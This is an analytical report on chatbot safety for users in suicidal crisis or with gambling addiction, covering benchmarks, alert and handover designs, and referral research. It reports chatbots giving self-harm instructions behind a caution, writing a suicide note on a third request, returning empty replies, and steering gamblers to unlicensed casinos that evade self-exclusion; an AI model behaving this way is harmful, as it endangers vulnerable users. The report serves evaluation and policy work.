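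### Noticing a crisis and failing to act

A chatbot may answer badly because it misses the risk, or because it detects the risk and still responds wrongly. Arnaiz-Rodriguez's study includes an example of the second failure, which a better classifier would not have prevented. GPT-4o mini, working as the classifier, correctly labelled a message about injuring oneself without pain as self-harm. The same model, working as the chatbot, replied with a list of medical explanations and advised seeking medical attention for an injury, but did not ask whether the user was in danger.

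Each model in the study answered each of 2,044 test messages three times. Overall, the share of harmful replies ranged from 0.26% for GPT-5 nano to 2.79% for Grok 4 Fast, whose share on self-harm was 17.5%. Many of Grok's harmful replies opened with a caution and then gave the dangerous instructions. According to Axios, Transluce also found that help and harm increasingly appear in the same response. A test that only checks for a helpline number would pass these replies.

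*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test from the data company Scale AI, provides the most detailed evidence on how systems act on risk. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, clinicians finalised a list of what a good final reply should do or avoid, with an average of about ten criteria weighted by importance. A language model had drafted most of the lists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of its criteria and added 1,731 of their own.

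Across 25 models, the best satisfied 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%. The median scores for particular skills were very uneven:

| What the reply should do | Median score |
|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% |
| Offer practical resources | 70.3% |
| Calm the situation | 46.0% |

Models did best when they only had to refrain from doing something. Their average scores barely rose as the danger grew, from 70.0% when the user was planning harm to 71.9% when the user was acting on it.

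Rein and colleagues then looked only at conversations in which the reply met every criterion for recognising the crisis. In 35.3% of these, the reply still left out at least one action the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular service or taking a safety step. This rate ranged from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest.

Models that missed one action usually still offered some help. The researchers coded a random 200 of these incomplete conversations, and 94.5% offered some route to another person, while 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. Only 8% offered nothing adequate to the danger. If the sample is typical, that is about 3% of all the conversations in which a model recognised the crisis. Nix's summary of research from the same month, that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources", would overstate this result, since the usual fault was a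 generic or incomplete referral.

The judges marked only the last reply, which makes some replies look worse than they were. In 21% of the incomplete conversations with several turns, the model had mentioned a route to help earlier but left it out of the last reply. A chatbot that repeated this information in every reply would score better, though one of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents found such repetition frustrating.

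Models seem to leave these actions out even when they are able to include them. For criteria that a model had failed, Rein and colleagues showed it its own reply and one that met the criterion. In cases making up 85% of the weighted marks at stake, the model could tell which reply met the criterion but did not choose it as the better message. When the missing item was a practical resource, 39.4% of the models' explanations defended the omission. Developers could presumably change this through training, once clinicians had settled what a good reply should contain. The models may sometimes be right that a shorter reply with one suggestion is kinder, but this experiment cannot show whether they are.

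*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) treats asking about suicide risk as a separate skill, needed after noticing the risk and before referring the user. The test, from the mental health company Spring Health, scores whether a chatbot detects possible suicide risk, confirms it with a direct question, guides the user to human care, talks supportively, and keeps to the limits of an AI. A language model plays 100 users, of whom 30 are at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk.

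*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) applied an earlier version of the test to 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found the most problems in whether the chatbots asked about risk. In half of the conversations, the automated judge gave the worst rating because the chatbot had not established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. Without asking, a chatbot has to guess how urgent its referral should be. In 23% of the conversations, the judge gave the worst rating because the chatbot had neither provided mental healthcare resources nor encouraged the user to turn to someone they trusted.

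### Silence, banners and apps

A safety filter can also fail by returning nothing. Claude Fable 5 gave an empty final reply in 7.5% of its attempts at DistressBench. Empty replies were most common in conversations where the user was becoming agitated, at 34.2%, compared with 0.8% in the category for suicide planning and preparation. Rein and colleagues conclude that the filter reacts more to surface hostility than to danger.

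The researchers also sorted the conversations by stage instead of by category, which complicates this finding. Replies came back blank 17.8% of the time when the user was planning some kind of harm, compared with 2.4% when the user was only contemplating it. A person in distress who gets an empty reply doesn't even get a phone number, and a test that rewards refusals would count that reply as a success. The newer Fable 5.1 returned empty replies in 1.7% of attempts. The researchers could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the gateway they used to reach the model, and people using the Claude app may not encounter it.

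DistressBench and VERA-MH both test models through the interface that developers use to build their own products. Consumer apps may add pop-up banners, extra filters or a route to human staff. Transluce, which obtained special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to compare the two, found that models were not generally safer in the apps, apart from the banners that point to sources of help. Tests through the developer interface are therefore a reasonable guide to what chatbots write, but they undercount how often users see a helpline.

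The banner's value also depends on detection. Anthropic told Axios that it uses classifiers designed to recognise signs of crisis and bring up support in real time. If such a classifier misses the request for a farewell note disguised as a writing task, the user gets the note without the banner.

### Simulated users and automated judges

These tests involved no real people in crisis, which is ethically preferable but limits what they can establish.

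| Test | Who supplies the user's messages | Who marks the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | 157 simulated users | Automated judges |
| Rein and colleagues | Clinicians and crisis counsellors, in a fixed script | Three language models, by majority |
| Belli and colleagues | A language model playing 100 characters | A language model answering up to 35 questions |
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez | Public datasets, one message at a time | GPT-4o mini |
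| Axios, on mpathic | Psychologists in role plays | Mpathic, using clinicians' scenarios |

Simulated users tend to be too forthcoming or odd. Bentley and colleagues had clinicians rate how openly each simulated user talked about suicidal thoughts, and the ratings matched the level set in the researchers' instructions only 36.5% of the time. The clinicians rated the realism of the users' writing 3 out of 5 and complained of repetition. This matters most for people who only hint at what is wrong. If the software cannot play such a person convincingly, a good score does not show that a chatbot would notice one.

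Scripts written by clinicians avoid that problem, but the user's next line stays the same whatever the chatbot says. Most of the longer DistressBench conversations have only three user messages. Rein and colleagues supplement them with 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make a single model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, fail. They succeeded in 18, most often by getting it to go along with the user during a crisis. This shows that persistent testers can make one model fail, but not how often ordinary long conversations go wrong.

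Transluce best addresses the criticism that simulated users are artificial. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and shared anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves, which Transluce used to make its simulated users more realistic. However, the two companies controlled what Transluce could learn about those chats.

Automated judges can rate conversations much as clinicians do, at least when the questions are precise. In the VERA-MH validation, three clinicians rated each conversation. Their agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the main automated judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. But the four judges the researchers tested each missed between 15% and 23% of the ratings that the clinicians considered potentially very harmful.

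*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026) compares four model judges with human experts across 70,000 ratings. It finds that the judges systematically inflated scores and were partly unreliable on safety.

Stanford HAI reported that experts who rate chatbot replies rarely agree, but Spring Health's six clinicians agreed more often. All six worked for the company that built the test. They had trained together and used a form with 30 defined items, which probably explains much of the difference. When they did disagree, the most common split was between the best rating and the worst.

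Judges can also reward length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. Muse Spark 1.2, the top model on DistressBench, wrote replies with a median of 747 words, against 320 for the whole group. When the researchers adjusted for length, it fell from first to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, because a reply that includes a safety plan needs more words, but a frightened person may not read a reply that long.

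The biggest gap in this evidence concerns false alarms. Nearly all the simulated users are at risk, and even in VERA-MH only a tenth of the characters have no suicide risk. Such tests can reveal missed danger, but they provide almost no evidence of how often a detector would wrongly flag the 998,500 people in a million who are not at risk.

### The field data operators already hold

Operators could measure sensitivity and precision directly from real conversations. They could find precision fairly easily by reading the flagged conversations. Sensitivity is much harder to measure, because someone has to search the unflagged conversations for people at risk. In the worked example, only about one unflagged user in 6,600 is at risk, so clinicians who read the chats of 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged users would expect to find one or two.

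A better design would sample conversations by score. Clinicians would read many conversations just below the threshold and fewer from further down, then weight the results to represent all users. They should not know which conversations the software had flagged. They should also record whether each person disclosed the danger openly, hinted at it, or mentioned it during another task, since the tests suggest that performance differs sharply between the three. An outside body would need to choose the sample. Transluce's agreements with three developers are a precedent for giving outsiders access.

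Clinicians can still misread a conversation, so researchers should also start with people known to have been harmed and work backwards. They could ask patients who came to hospital after a suicide attempt or an overdose for consent to read their chatbot conversations from the preceding weeks. That would show how many of these patients had given some sign of risk, whether the software flagged it, and what the chatbot said next. People who died would be missing unless their families agreed to take part, and the findings would not apply to users who never came to harm.

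Developers would have a strong case for answering within limits if both studies found that the software recognised about nine in ten people at risk, including most of those who only hinted at it, and then asked about the danger and offered a usable route to help. If it recognised fewer than half of those who hinted, the limits would often fail to take effect for the people who needed them. Operators would then do better to build safeguards that don't depend on detecting risk, such as an easy way to reach a person in every conversation and a ban on unsolicited sales pitches.

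## Does passing a conversation to a person bring help?

Passing a conversation to a person helps only if somebody answers, understands the problem and can do something about it. Referrals, handovers and alerts differ in how quickly someone can help and how much that person is told about the case.

| | Who must act | How fast | What the person receiving the case knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | The user | When the user makes contact and somebody answers | Whatever the user explains |
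| Handover | A member of staff | Within minutes if someone is free, otherwise the next shift | The conversation or a summary of it |
| Alert | A friend, relative or parent | After any review, once they read the message | Often only that there is a concern |

### Trusted Contact

OpenAI introduced an alert for adults in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and its help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the feature works as follows:

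1. Enrolment: the user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings, and that person must accept within a week. The feature is not available in workplace accounts.
2. Flag: software detects that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
3. Notice: ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation personally.
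4. Review: a small team of trained people reads the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish in under an hour.
5. Message: if the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact gets a short email, text or app notification.

ChatGPT's message tells the contact that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks them to check in with the user. It includes none of the conversation. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend* quotes the opening, which says only that the user "may be going through a difficult time".

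The notice to the user is the best part of the design. Nobody contacts a friend without the user's knowledge, and the user may decide to ring the friend first. The notice also gives someone who wants no interference a chance to stop typing or explain the message away.

Although an hour is quick for a review, it is slow for an emergency, and the target does not cover the time before the contact reads the message. OpenAI says that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service. Even a contact who reads the message at once won't know whether the user has a suicide plan. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises asking directly about suicide, trying another way to reach the person if they don't answer, and calling emergency services if the danger seems immediate. This advice is sound, but it is a lot to absorb for someone who opens the message on a bus. OpenAI could let users write part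 of the message in advance, for example "Please come round, and don't ring my dad."

In MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, calls the feature a small step in the right direction. She points out that users can switch to an account with no contact set up, and that a friend who declines the invitation could add to the user's distress. OpenAI told the reporter it had seen "good adoption" but gave no figures.

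### Alerts to parents and referrals from Claude

Trusted Contact grew out of OpenAI's alerts for parents. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when there are signs of acute distress. The main difference is that an adult using Trusted Contact chooses who is alerted and can pick the friend most likely to respond well, whereas a teenager's alert goes to a parent, who may be part of the problem.

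Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, warn that involving a parent can put some young people at risk, and that researchers do not yet know how to identify those cases. They also say that some suicidal young people avoid help because they fear their parents will be told. OpenAI could reduce the problem by letting a teenager and parent agree on a second adult, such as an aunt, whom reviewers could contact instead, though this would not help a teenager who is afraid to raise the subject with the parent.

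Anthropic relies on referring users to helplines. In December 2025 it described a banner in its Claude app that appears when software detects possible suicide risk. The banner lists helplines from ThroughLine, a company that maintains a checked list covering more than 170 countries. The user controls who finds out, but has to contact the helpline themselves. Zuromski and colleagues report that some companies now let users contact a crisis line from inside the chat, so they don't have to copy down a number.

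### When clinicians make the call

An operator with clinicians can contact the user directly. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) tried this with Sona, a mental health chatbot, and two groups of American adults recruited online. Clinicians received an alert if a participant reported, on a standard questionnaire, any recent thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. For the second group, software also checked each conversation after it ended.

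| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| People who triggered an alert | 81 | 172 |
| Average time to first attempt at contact | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| People the clinicians reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |

The clinicians acted quickly but failed to reach most people. In July they added text messages, which accounted for 28 of the 98 successful contacts with July participants. Those participants had more symptoms at the start, so the texts may not explain the whole improvement. In April, only two of the 56 people who had not answered the phone replied to an email.

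Clinicians completed 71 suicide risk assessments in the July group, and only one found that the person was having suicidal thoughts at the time. That participant had not responded to calls, emails or texts a month earlier, but this time answered a text, described concrete plans for suicide and declined to make a safety plan. The clinician could not reach the participant's emergency contact and asked a county crisis service to check on the participant. When the service sent local police, the participant denied any suicidal intent.

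It is hard to say whether this was a success. Someone in apparent danger got help in person, which would not have happened if the clinicians had given up after the first month. But the help came from police officers, whom many people dread. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the calls made anyone safer.

### Handover in a company's service

Companies that already employ customer service staff should find handover easier, because the customer is present and has asked for something. Suppose the insurer's customer sends the message about the mother's policy, the death and the betting at 11:40 on a Sunday night.

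The chatbot should explain how to claim, then offer to pass the customer to the bereavement team. It should ask before it does so. If the customer agrees, it should show them the summary it intends to send:

"Mother died in March. Wants to claim on her policy. Has started betting again."

The customer can edit this. Many people would delete the last sentence, and the insurer should respect that, since it can pay the claim without knowing about the betting. It should not keep the deleted sentence in a customer file its marketing team can search. Customers who leave it in may want help, perhaps with getting the payout in stages.

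The team needs training to discuss a death without rushing, and to hear about gambling without lecturing or attempting treatment. Whoever takes the case should read the summary first and open with something like "I'm sorry about your mum. I have the policy here." The customer should not have to explain the death again to each new employee.

Nobody on the team is working at that hour, so the chatbot should say so and offer a call at a time the customer chooses. Meanwhile, it can supply the claim form and mention a gambling helpline that is open overnight. A vague promise that someone will be in touch is much worse. One of Sona's users suggested telling people how long to expect to wait, so that the call would surprise them less.

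Worrying messages can arrive outside office hours. In July, Sona's clinicians covered the whole day from Monday to Friday, but eight of the 50 alerts from conversations came at the weekend. An insurer would see far fewer emergencies and could pay an outside crisis service to cover nights and leave ordinary bereavement cases until morning.

Somebody has to notice if the callback fails, and Glasner and colleagues describe a simple way to ensure this. The first clinician to take an alert marked it with an eyes emoji so that colleagues knew who was dealing with it. Software then kept prompting clinicians until they had recorded the outcome, and all 365 alerts ended with a complete record. An insurer could copy this cheaply with a rule that an unanswered call leads to a text and then a second call.

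Some automated services offer no handover. OpenAI's AI phone line for questions about its products, for example, cannot connect a caller to a live agent or start an escalation. This may be tolerable for a billing question, but a bereaved caller trying to close a relative's account would have to start again elsewhere.

### The reviewers' workload

When a risk is rare, human reviewers can spend most of their time on false alarms. In the earlier precision example, software that was 90% sensitive and 99% specific produced 11,335 flags a week for every million users. Spending five minutes on each flag would take reviewers about 945 hours a week, including about 830 hours on people who were not at risk.

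If each reviewer reads flags for 30 hours a week, a million users would need about 32 reviewers. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so at the same rates it would need about 28,000. The stricter threshold in the same example would cut that to around 5,100, but the software would then miss 450 of the 1,500 people at risk in each million users.

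OpenAI appears to avoid most of this work with Trusted Contact, because the feature applies only to people who have enrolled. If 2% of users enrolled and were flagged at the average rate, OpenAI would need fewer than 600 reviewers for the feature, but it would send no alerts about the other 98%, however good the software was.

Five minutes is also only enough time to read an exchange. Talking for half an hour to each of the 1,350 people correctly flagged in a million would take staff another 675 hours a week.

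Because about seven in every eight flags are false, reviewers may also come to expect false alarms and miss a real one. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes an alleged example. The plaintiff says OpenAI's software flagged and deactivated a user's account in August 2025, and that an employee restored it the next day, although the chat logs named people he was targeting. If that is true, the employee wrongly overrode a correct flag.

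### Whether people follow referrals

Referral needs no reviewers, but many people ignore it. None of the crisis survey respondents mentioned earlier reported calling a helpline after talking to a chatbot. Ajmani and colleagues found that 52.8% of the 53 respondents had never tried a helpline, and only three said they were often or always likely to try one.

Contact with a helpline does not guarantee further care. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reviews 24 studies, including a study of 376 callers to the American national helpline. Of the suicidal and other crisis callers whom the helpline referred to mental health care, 44% went on to use it.

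A chatbot might get more people to call a crisis service if it asked why they didn't want to. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, tested this on Koko, an app where users support one another. Software and moderators identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis. All saw a list of crisis services, and half were also asked how likely they were to use one. Those who said "not likely" could choose a reason and read a short reply to it.

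Only 21.8% of those asked said they were very likely to use a service. The reasons the others gave most often were:

- they just wanted to chat (53.1%);
- they didn't want anyone to call the police (42.5%);
- their thoughts were too intense (30.7%);
- they didn't trust professionals (19.7%);
- they didn't have a phone (13.7%).

People who chose the reason about the police read that helplines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases. Among participants who answered a follow-up several hours later, 48.9% of the group that got the extra questions said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the other group. But fewer than half of the participants answered. If everyone who didn't answer hadn't used a service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or roughly one extra person for every 23 who got the questions. That gain is small, but the questions take almost no effort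 to ask. The results are also self-reported, and one of the researchers co-founded Koko.

*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024), a Dutch trial of the same idea, had less encouraging results. It recruited visitors to a helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts but little inclination to get in touch. Half of them read a reply tailored to their reason for not getting in touch, with quotes from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. The other half read general advice. Of those who finished, 33.1% of the tailored-reply group and 35.7% of the general-advice group clicked through to the helpline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, people who read the tailored reply said they were more likely to make contact later.

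The two trials may not conflict. In the Dutch trial, both groups had to say what was holding them back, and only the reply differed. In the Koko trial, the comparison group was never asked. Perhaps the question accounts for most of the effect, because it makes people think about the decision. About a third of each Dutch group clicked, whereas fewer than 10% of people who take the website's ordinary self-test go on to the contact page. However, people who volunteer for a study may be more willing to click, so a new trial would have to test the question separately from the reply.

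Current chatbots rarely ask users what is stopping them from getting help. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down each referral, up to ten times. Nearly every chatbot recommended help in its first reply, but they differed widely in how long they persisted. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help asked what was stopping them.

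Repeating a referral to outside help is different from asking about the person's safety. After the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply to a refusal but rarely mentioned outside help again. Chatbots that stopped making referrals sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support. In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner.

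The refusals were scripted in identical words and sent through the developer interface, so an ordinary app might behave differently. Nobody knows how many times a chatbot should repeat a referral. Asking once what is putting the person off, then addressing that worry, seems more useful than repeatedly giving the phone number.

### Disclosures that reached nobody

Adam Raine, a Californian school student, died by suicide in 2025, aged 16. His parents allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT contributed to his death. Fortune (2025) reports that he mentioned suicide 213 times and that OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages as self-harm content. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the family says OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or sent them to human reviewers, as it allegedly did to block requests for copyrighted material.

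OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. In its court filing, the company says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

Both sides' numbers could be right, because a chatbot can recommend help 100 times and software can flag 377 messages without any other person finding out. If the family's account is correct, detection did not fail. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, after Adam's death. Even with those controls, an alert would have depended on his parents linking their account to his, and nobody can say whether it would have saved him.

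Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. Her best friend later looked through her laptop and found months of conversations with ChatGPT, which Sophie had instructed to act as a therapist called Harry. MPR News reports that the chatbot recommended professional help and gave her the national helpline number, though it is unclear whether she called. Her parents, best friend and human therapist did not know she was suicidal. The chatbot twice refused to write a suicide note for her, then wrote one when she asked a third time.

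That request was an unusually clear warning. Sophie's mother, Laura Reiley, believes that Sophie would have opened up to other people without the chatbot, and might still be alive. This is plausible but impossible to check. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the conversations, says the chatbot should have explored why Sophie didn't want to tell her therapist. In the study by Nepal and colleagues, 98% of the replies left out this question.

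Trusted Contact did not exist when Sophie died, and it might not have helped. She would have had to name someone in advance, and Reiley thinks she was deeply ashamed of falling apart. Wilcox would like a trained person to be able to join a conversation like Sophie's. That might have suited her better than an alert, because she could have talked to a stranger without her family finding out. Zuromski and colleagues, who work for Crisis Text Line and so have a stake in the idea, say nobody has tested whether a live transfer from a chatbot to a crisis counsellor improves outcomes.

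### The case against escalation

Opponents of escalation say it can bring people what they were trying to avoid. More than four in ten of Koko's reluctant users didn't want the police involved. Jaroszewski and colleagues also cite research in which 40% of suicidal callers to crisis lines feared they would end up in hospital. Such fears are reasonable even if police visits are rare, since a forced hospital stay can lead someone to lose their job or their trust in doctors.

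Alerts and human review also take away privacy. A person who would never discuss a relapse with a colleague may tell a chatbot because no human is listening, which is no longer true once staff read flagged conversations. Relatives will remember an alert even if it was false, and it could change how they treat the person for years. The risk is greater for addiction than for suicidal thoughts, because a partner or employer who learns about drug use may punish the person for it.

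The most serious objection is that people will stop disclosing that they are at risk. As a rough calculation, suppose 1,500 people at risk tell a chatbot, software flags 90% of them, and clinicians reach 42% of those flagged, the same share as in Sona's July group. About 570 people would talk to a clinician. If fear of being reported led a fifth of the 1,500 to keep quiet, that number would fall to about 460. The 300 who kept quiet would also lose any useful reply or referral from the chatbot, and they might well include the people who most needed help.

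Nobody has measured how many people would keep quiet. In April, clinicians failed to reach 56 Sona users, 48 of whom later talked to the chatbot again. The attempts did not drive most of these users away, though they may have made them more guarded. The seven people who agreed to interviews generally appreciated the contact, and one respected the app more because somebody was monitoring it. But several were surprised that a person called, even when they remembered the app's warning. One was uneasy about giving relatives' phone numbers to a stranger who had called unexpectedly.

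These objections are strong reasons to limit alerts, but they give little reason to avoid handovers that the user accepts. Before a conversation starts, operators should explain on a separate page, not deep in the terms of use, who may read it and who may be told about it. If the user is an adult, operators should alert only someone the user has chosen. When a user mentions grief, a relapse or a frightening diagnosis, the system should normally offer help that the user can turn down.

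### Legal rights to reach a person

Directive (EU) 2023/2673 gives consumers who buy financial services at a distance, for instance online, the right to speak to a person on request if the seller uses online tools such as chatbots. The right applies before the customer signs a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. These rules have applied since June 19, 2026.

The directive is meant to ensure that customers understand what they are buying. If a chatbot promoted an investment product to an EU customer, the customer could insist on talking to an employee. Someone who only wanted to claim on a dead parent's policy would have a weaker case, because they are not buying anything. Other EU laws may apply instead where they already govern how firms must explain a product. The directive does not cover a British insurer dealing with a customer in Britain, and it does not require the employee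 to know anything about grief or gambling.

EU and UK data protection law gives people a right to human intervention when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. If the insurer's system rejected the claim automatically, the customer could ask a person to review it. But the right doesn't cover a cold or useless reply from a chatbot, because that isn't a decision of this kind.

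Laws on companion chatbots come closer to covering distress, but they mostly require referrals. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. None of these rules entitles users to speak to a trained person simply because they are bereaved or have relapsed. A modest reform would require any company that already employs customer service staff to transfer customers to a person when they ask, and to offer a scheduled callback when nobody is free.

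### Outcome data that operators have not published

OpenAI has not said how many people have set up Trusted Contact, how many alerts it has sent, or how often its reviewers meet the one-hour target. For parental controls, it has reported only "encouraging engagement" from families. Zuromski and colleagues found no research on whether young people use the services that chatbots recommend. They note that the companies hold the data on who clicks. Companies that transfer customers to bereavement teams could also report how many callbacks they complete and how many people give up while waiting.

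Even complete figures of this kind would measure activity more than benefit. An operator also needs to know whether the user talked to anyone, whether that person helped, and whether the user would confide in the chatbot again. To find out, OpenAI could invite a random half of its adult users to set up Trusted Contact. Outside researchers could then ask consenting users in both halves whether they talked to another person within a day of a flagged conversation. The researchers should also compare how often each half mentions suicide, because if the invited users began to mention it less, that would suggest they were hiding it.

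If more of the invited users talked to someone and disclosures held steady, OpenAI would have good reason to promote the feature to everyone. If disclosures fell sharply, it would do better to improve its referrals, starting with the question about what is stopping people from calling.

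## Do safeguards extend to gambling and drug addiction?

Trusted Contact and most crisis banners depend on software that scans for suicidal thoughts. That software may not flag somebody with a gambling problem who asks which online casino pays out fastest, even though a quick, helpful answer would harm them.

### Asking a chatbot for a casino

Peigné and Portocarrero (2026), in *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites*, describe a two-week test by Investigate Europe, a cross-border group of journalists. The reporters questioned seven chatbots in ten European countries, using the national languages. Some questions were ordinary, such as which casinos had the biggest bonuses. Others asked for casinos that skip age or identity checks, or that are not covered by self-exclusion schemes such as GamStop in the UK and Oasis in Germany. People join these schemes to block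 their own access to every licensed gambling site in the country.

Three quarters of the replies recommended sites with no European licence. The chatbots differed in how readily they did so:

| Chatbot | What the reporters found |
|---|---|
| Grok, Meta AI, Gemini | Recommended unlicensed operators in all ten countries when asked for sites without identity checks or outside self-exclusion |
| ChatGPT | Promoted ten casinos in Greece, all on the regulator's blacklist, after a question about bonuses and fast payouts |
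| Copilot | Recommended unlicensed casinos in Austria; in France, listed ten without identity checks but warned of the risks |
| Le Chat | Routinely promoted illicit sites, including in France, its home country |
| Claude | Was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed operators |

When reporters asked for casinos outside GamStop, all seven chatbots recommended sites that might get round the scheme. People who join GamStop have usually decided, while calm, to protect themselves from gambling when they have less control. Meta AI's chatbot called the restrictions "a real pain", according to eWeek's *AI Chatbots Point Users to Illegal Gambling Sites, Investigation Finds*.

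OpenAI told the reporters that ChatGPT had refused to facilitate illicit behaviour and had offered facts and lawful alternatives instead. That seems inconsistent with the ten blacklisted Greek casinos, though the company may have meant other prompts. It also cited its work on recognising emotional distress, but this does little to help a user who sounds cheerful about a bonus. Microsoft cited Copilot's automated safety systems and human review. The other companies did not reply.

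Paulo Dimas, who runs Portugal's Center for Responsible AI, blames the training data. He says illegal operators fill the web with promotional pages, and the models pick up the sales language. If he is right, developers could fix much of the problem by having the chatbot check a national register of licensed operators before it names a casino.

Safeguards had not extended to gambling and drug addiction by the autumn. *Dutch Study Finds AI Chatbots Present Unlicensed Casinos As KSA-Approved* (Walsh, 2026) reports a test of ten AI tools, all of which named at least one operator without a Dutch licence. Five declined the first two prompts in a series presented as research, then gave names on the third. Copilot listed 50 "legal" casinos, including unlicensed ones, and wrongly stated that all were connected to the Dutch self-exclusion register. *New study finds AI assistants wrongly label unlicensed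 casinos as KSA-approved* (Evans, 2026) dates the tests to August and September.

The Dutch study's publisher certifies affiliates, the websites that earn money by sending gamblers to casinos. Those sites compete with chatbots for visitors, so the publisher has a reason to look for chatbot failures. It also acknowledges that its sample is only indicative. Still, its results are close to those of Investigate Europe, which has no such incentive.

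Chatbots often fail to apply a rule that they can state when asked. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, tested five chatbots ten times each. When asked directly whether betting on elections is legal in Texas, the chatbots mentioned the state's prohibition every time. When asked in a fresh conversation where somebody in Austin could put $100 on the Senate race, they directed the user to a betting venue in 48 of 50 runs, and fewer than half of those first replies mentioned the prohibition. The venues argue that federal rules override the state's law, and none of the simulated users had an addiction. But DistressBench found a similar failure in conversations about suicide, where models recognised the crisis but left out the action it called for.

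All three tests mainly measure whether chatbots respect gambling law, which is a poor measure of whether they protect people with addictions. A chatbot that recommended only licensed casinos would pass the Dutch test even if it recommended one to a man who had just said he had relapsed. A ban on AI therapy would not stop that, nor would a ban on selling if the operator earned nothing from the recommendation. A selling ban might apply to Google, Perplexity and Grok, however, because they have partnerships to show data from the two venues that kept appearing in the Texas answers.

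### When the request is the warning sign

People who have never excluded themselves from gambling have little reason to ask for a casino outside GamStop. In October 2026, Gambling.com, a website that itself recommends casinos, covered two studies by the Gambling Commission. The first, *UKGC Study* (2026), used bank data to find people who had repeatedly paid illegal gambling sites. Of these, 45% scored 8 or more, the usual threshold for problem gambling, on a nine-question screening test called the Problem Gambling Severity Index. The second, *Gambling Commission* (2026), lists searches for sites outside GamStop and wariness of data checks among the main routes to illegal gambling.

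On these figures, a flag on requests for an unlicensed casino would be right nearly half the time, if the people who ask resemble those who repeatedly pay one. That resemblance is a guess, since many people ask once out of curiosity or because they dislike handing over bank statements. By comparison, software that looks for suicidal users among everyone on a general assistant might be right roughly one time in eight, on the assumptions used earlier. A false flag on a casino request would also do very little harm, because the chatbot could respond by declining to name a site, asking whether the person had excluded themselves from gambling, and mentioning software that blocks gambling websites.

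Here too, a simple rule would catch most such requests without a subtle classifier, because the user often names the scheme they want to avoid.

### Early ratings from people who treat gamblers

Early research mostly studied an easier case, in which the user talks openly about the problem. *Can Large Language Models address problem gambling?* turned the nine questions of the Problem Gambling Severity Index into nine prompts and gave them to two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Twenty-three treatment professionals, with more than 17,000 hours of combined experience, wrote their own replies and then chose between the two models' answers without knowing which model had written each one.

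Llama received more votes on seven of the nine prompts, but the overall preference was slight and doesn't show that either model's answers were good enough to give a client. The experts objected that some answers were long-winded or easy to misread, and that some encouraged people to keep gambling. A chatbot might do that by suggesting a budget to someone who needs to stop altogether.

### How a disclosure loses its influence

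People who disclose an addiction often go on to talk about something else. In September 2025 a journalist asked ChatGPT and Gemini for sports betting advice, then asked a question that referred to a gambling problem, then asked for betting advice again. Both chatbots gave advice the second time without acknowledging the question about problem gambling, according to Freeman News' *CNET* (2025). Yumei He, who teaches management science at Tulane University, thought the models had probably weighed the first prompt more heavily than the second.

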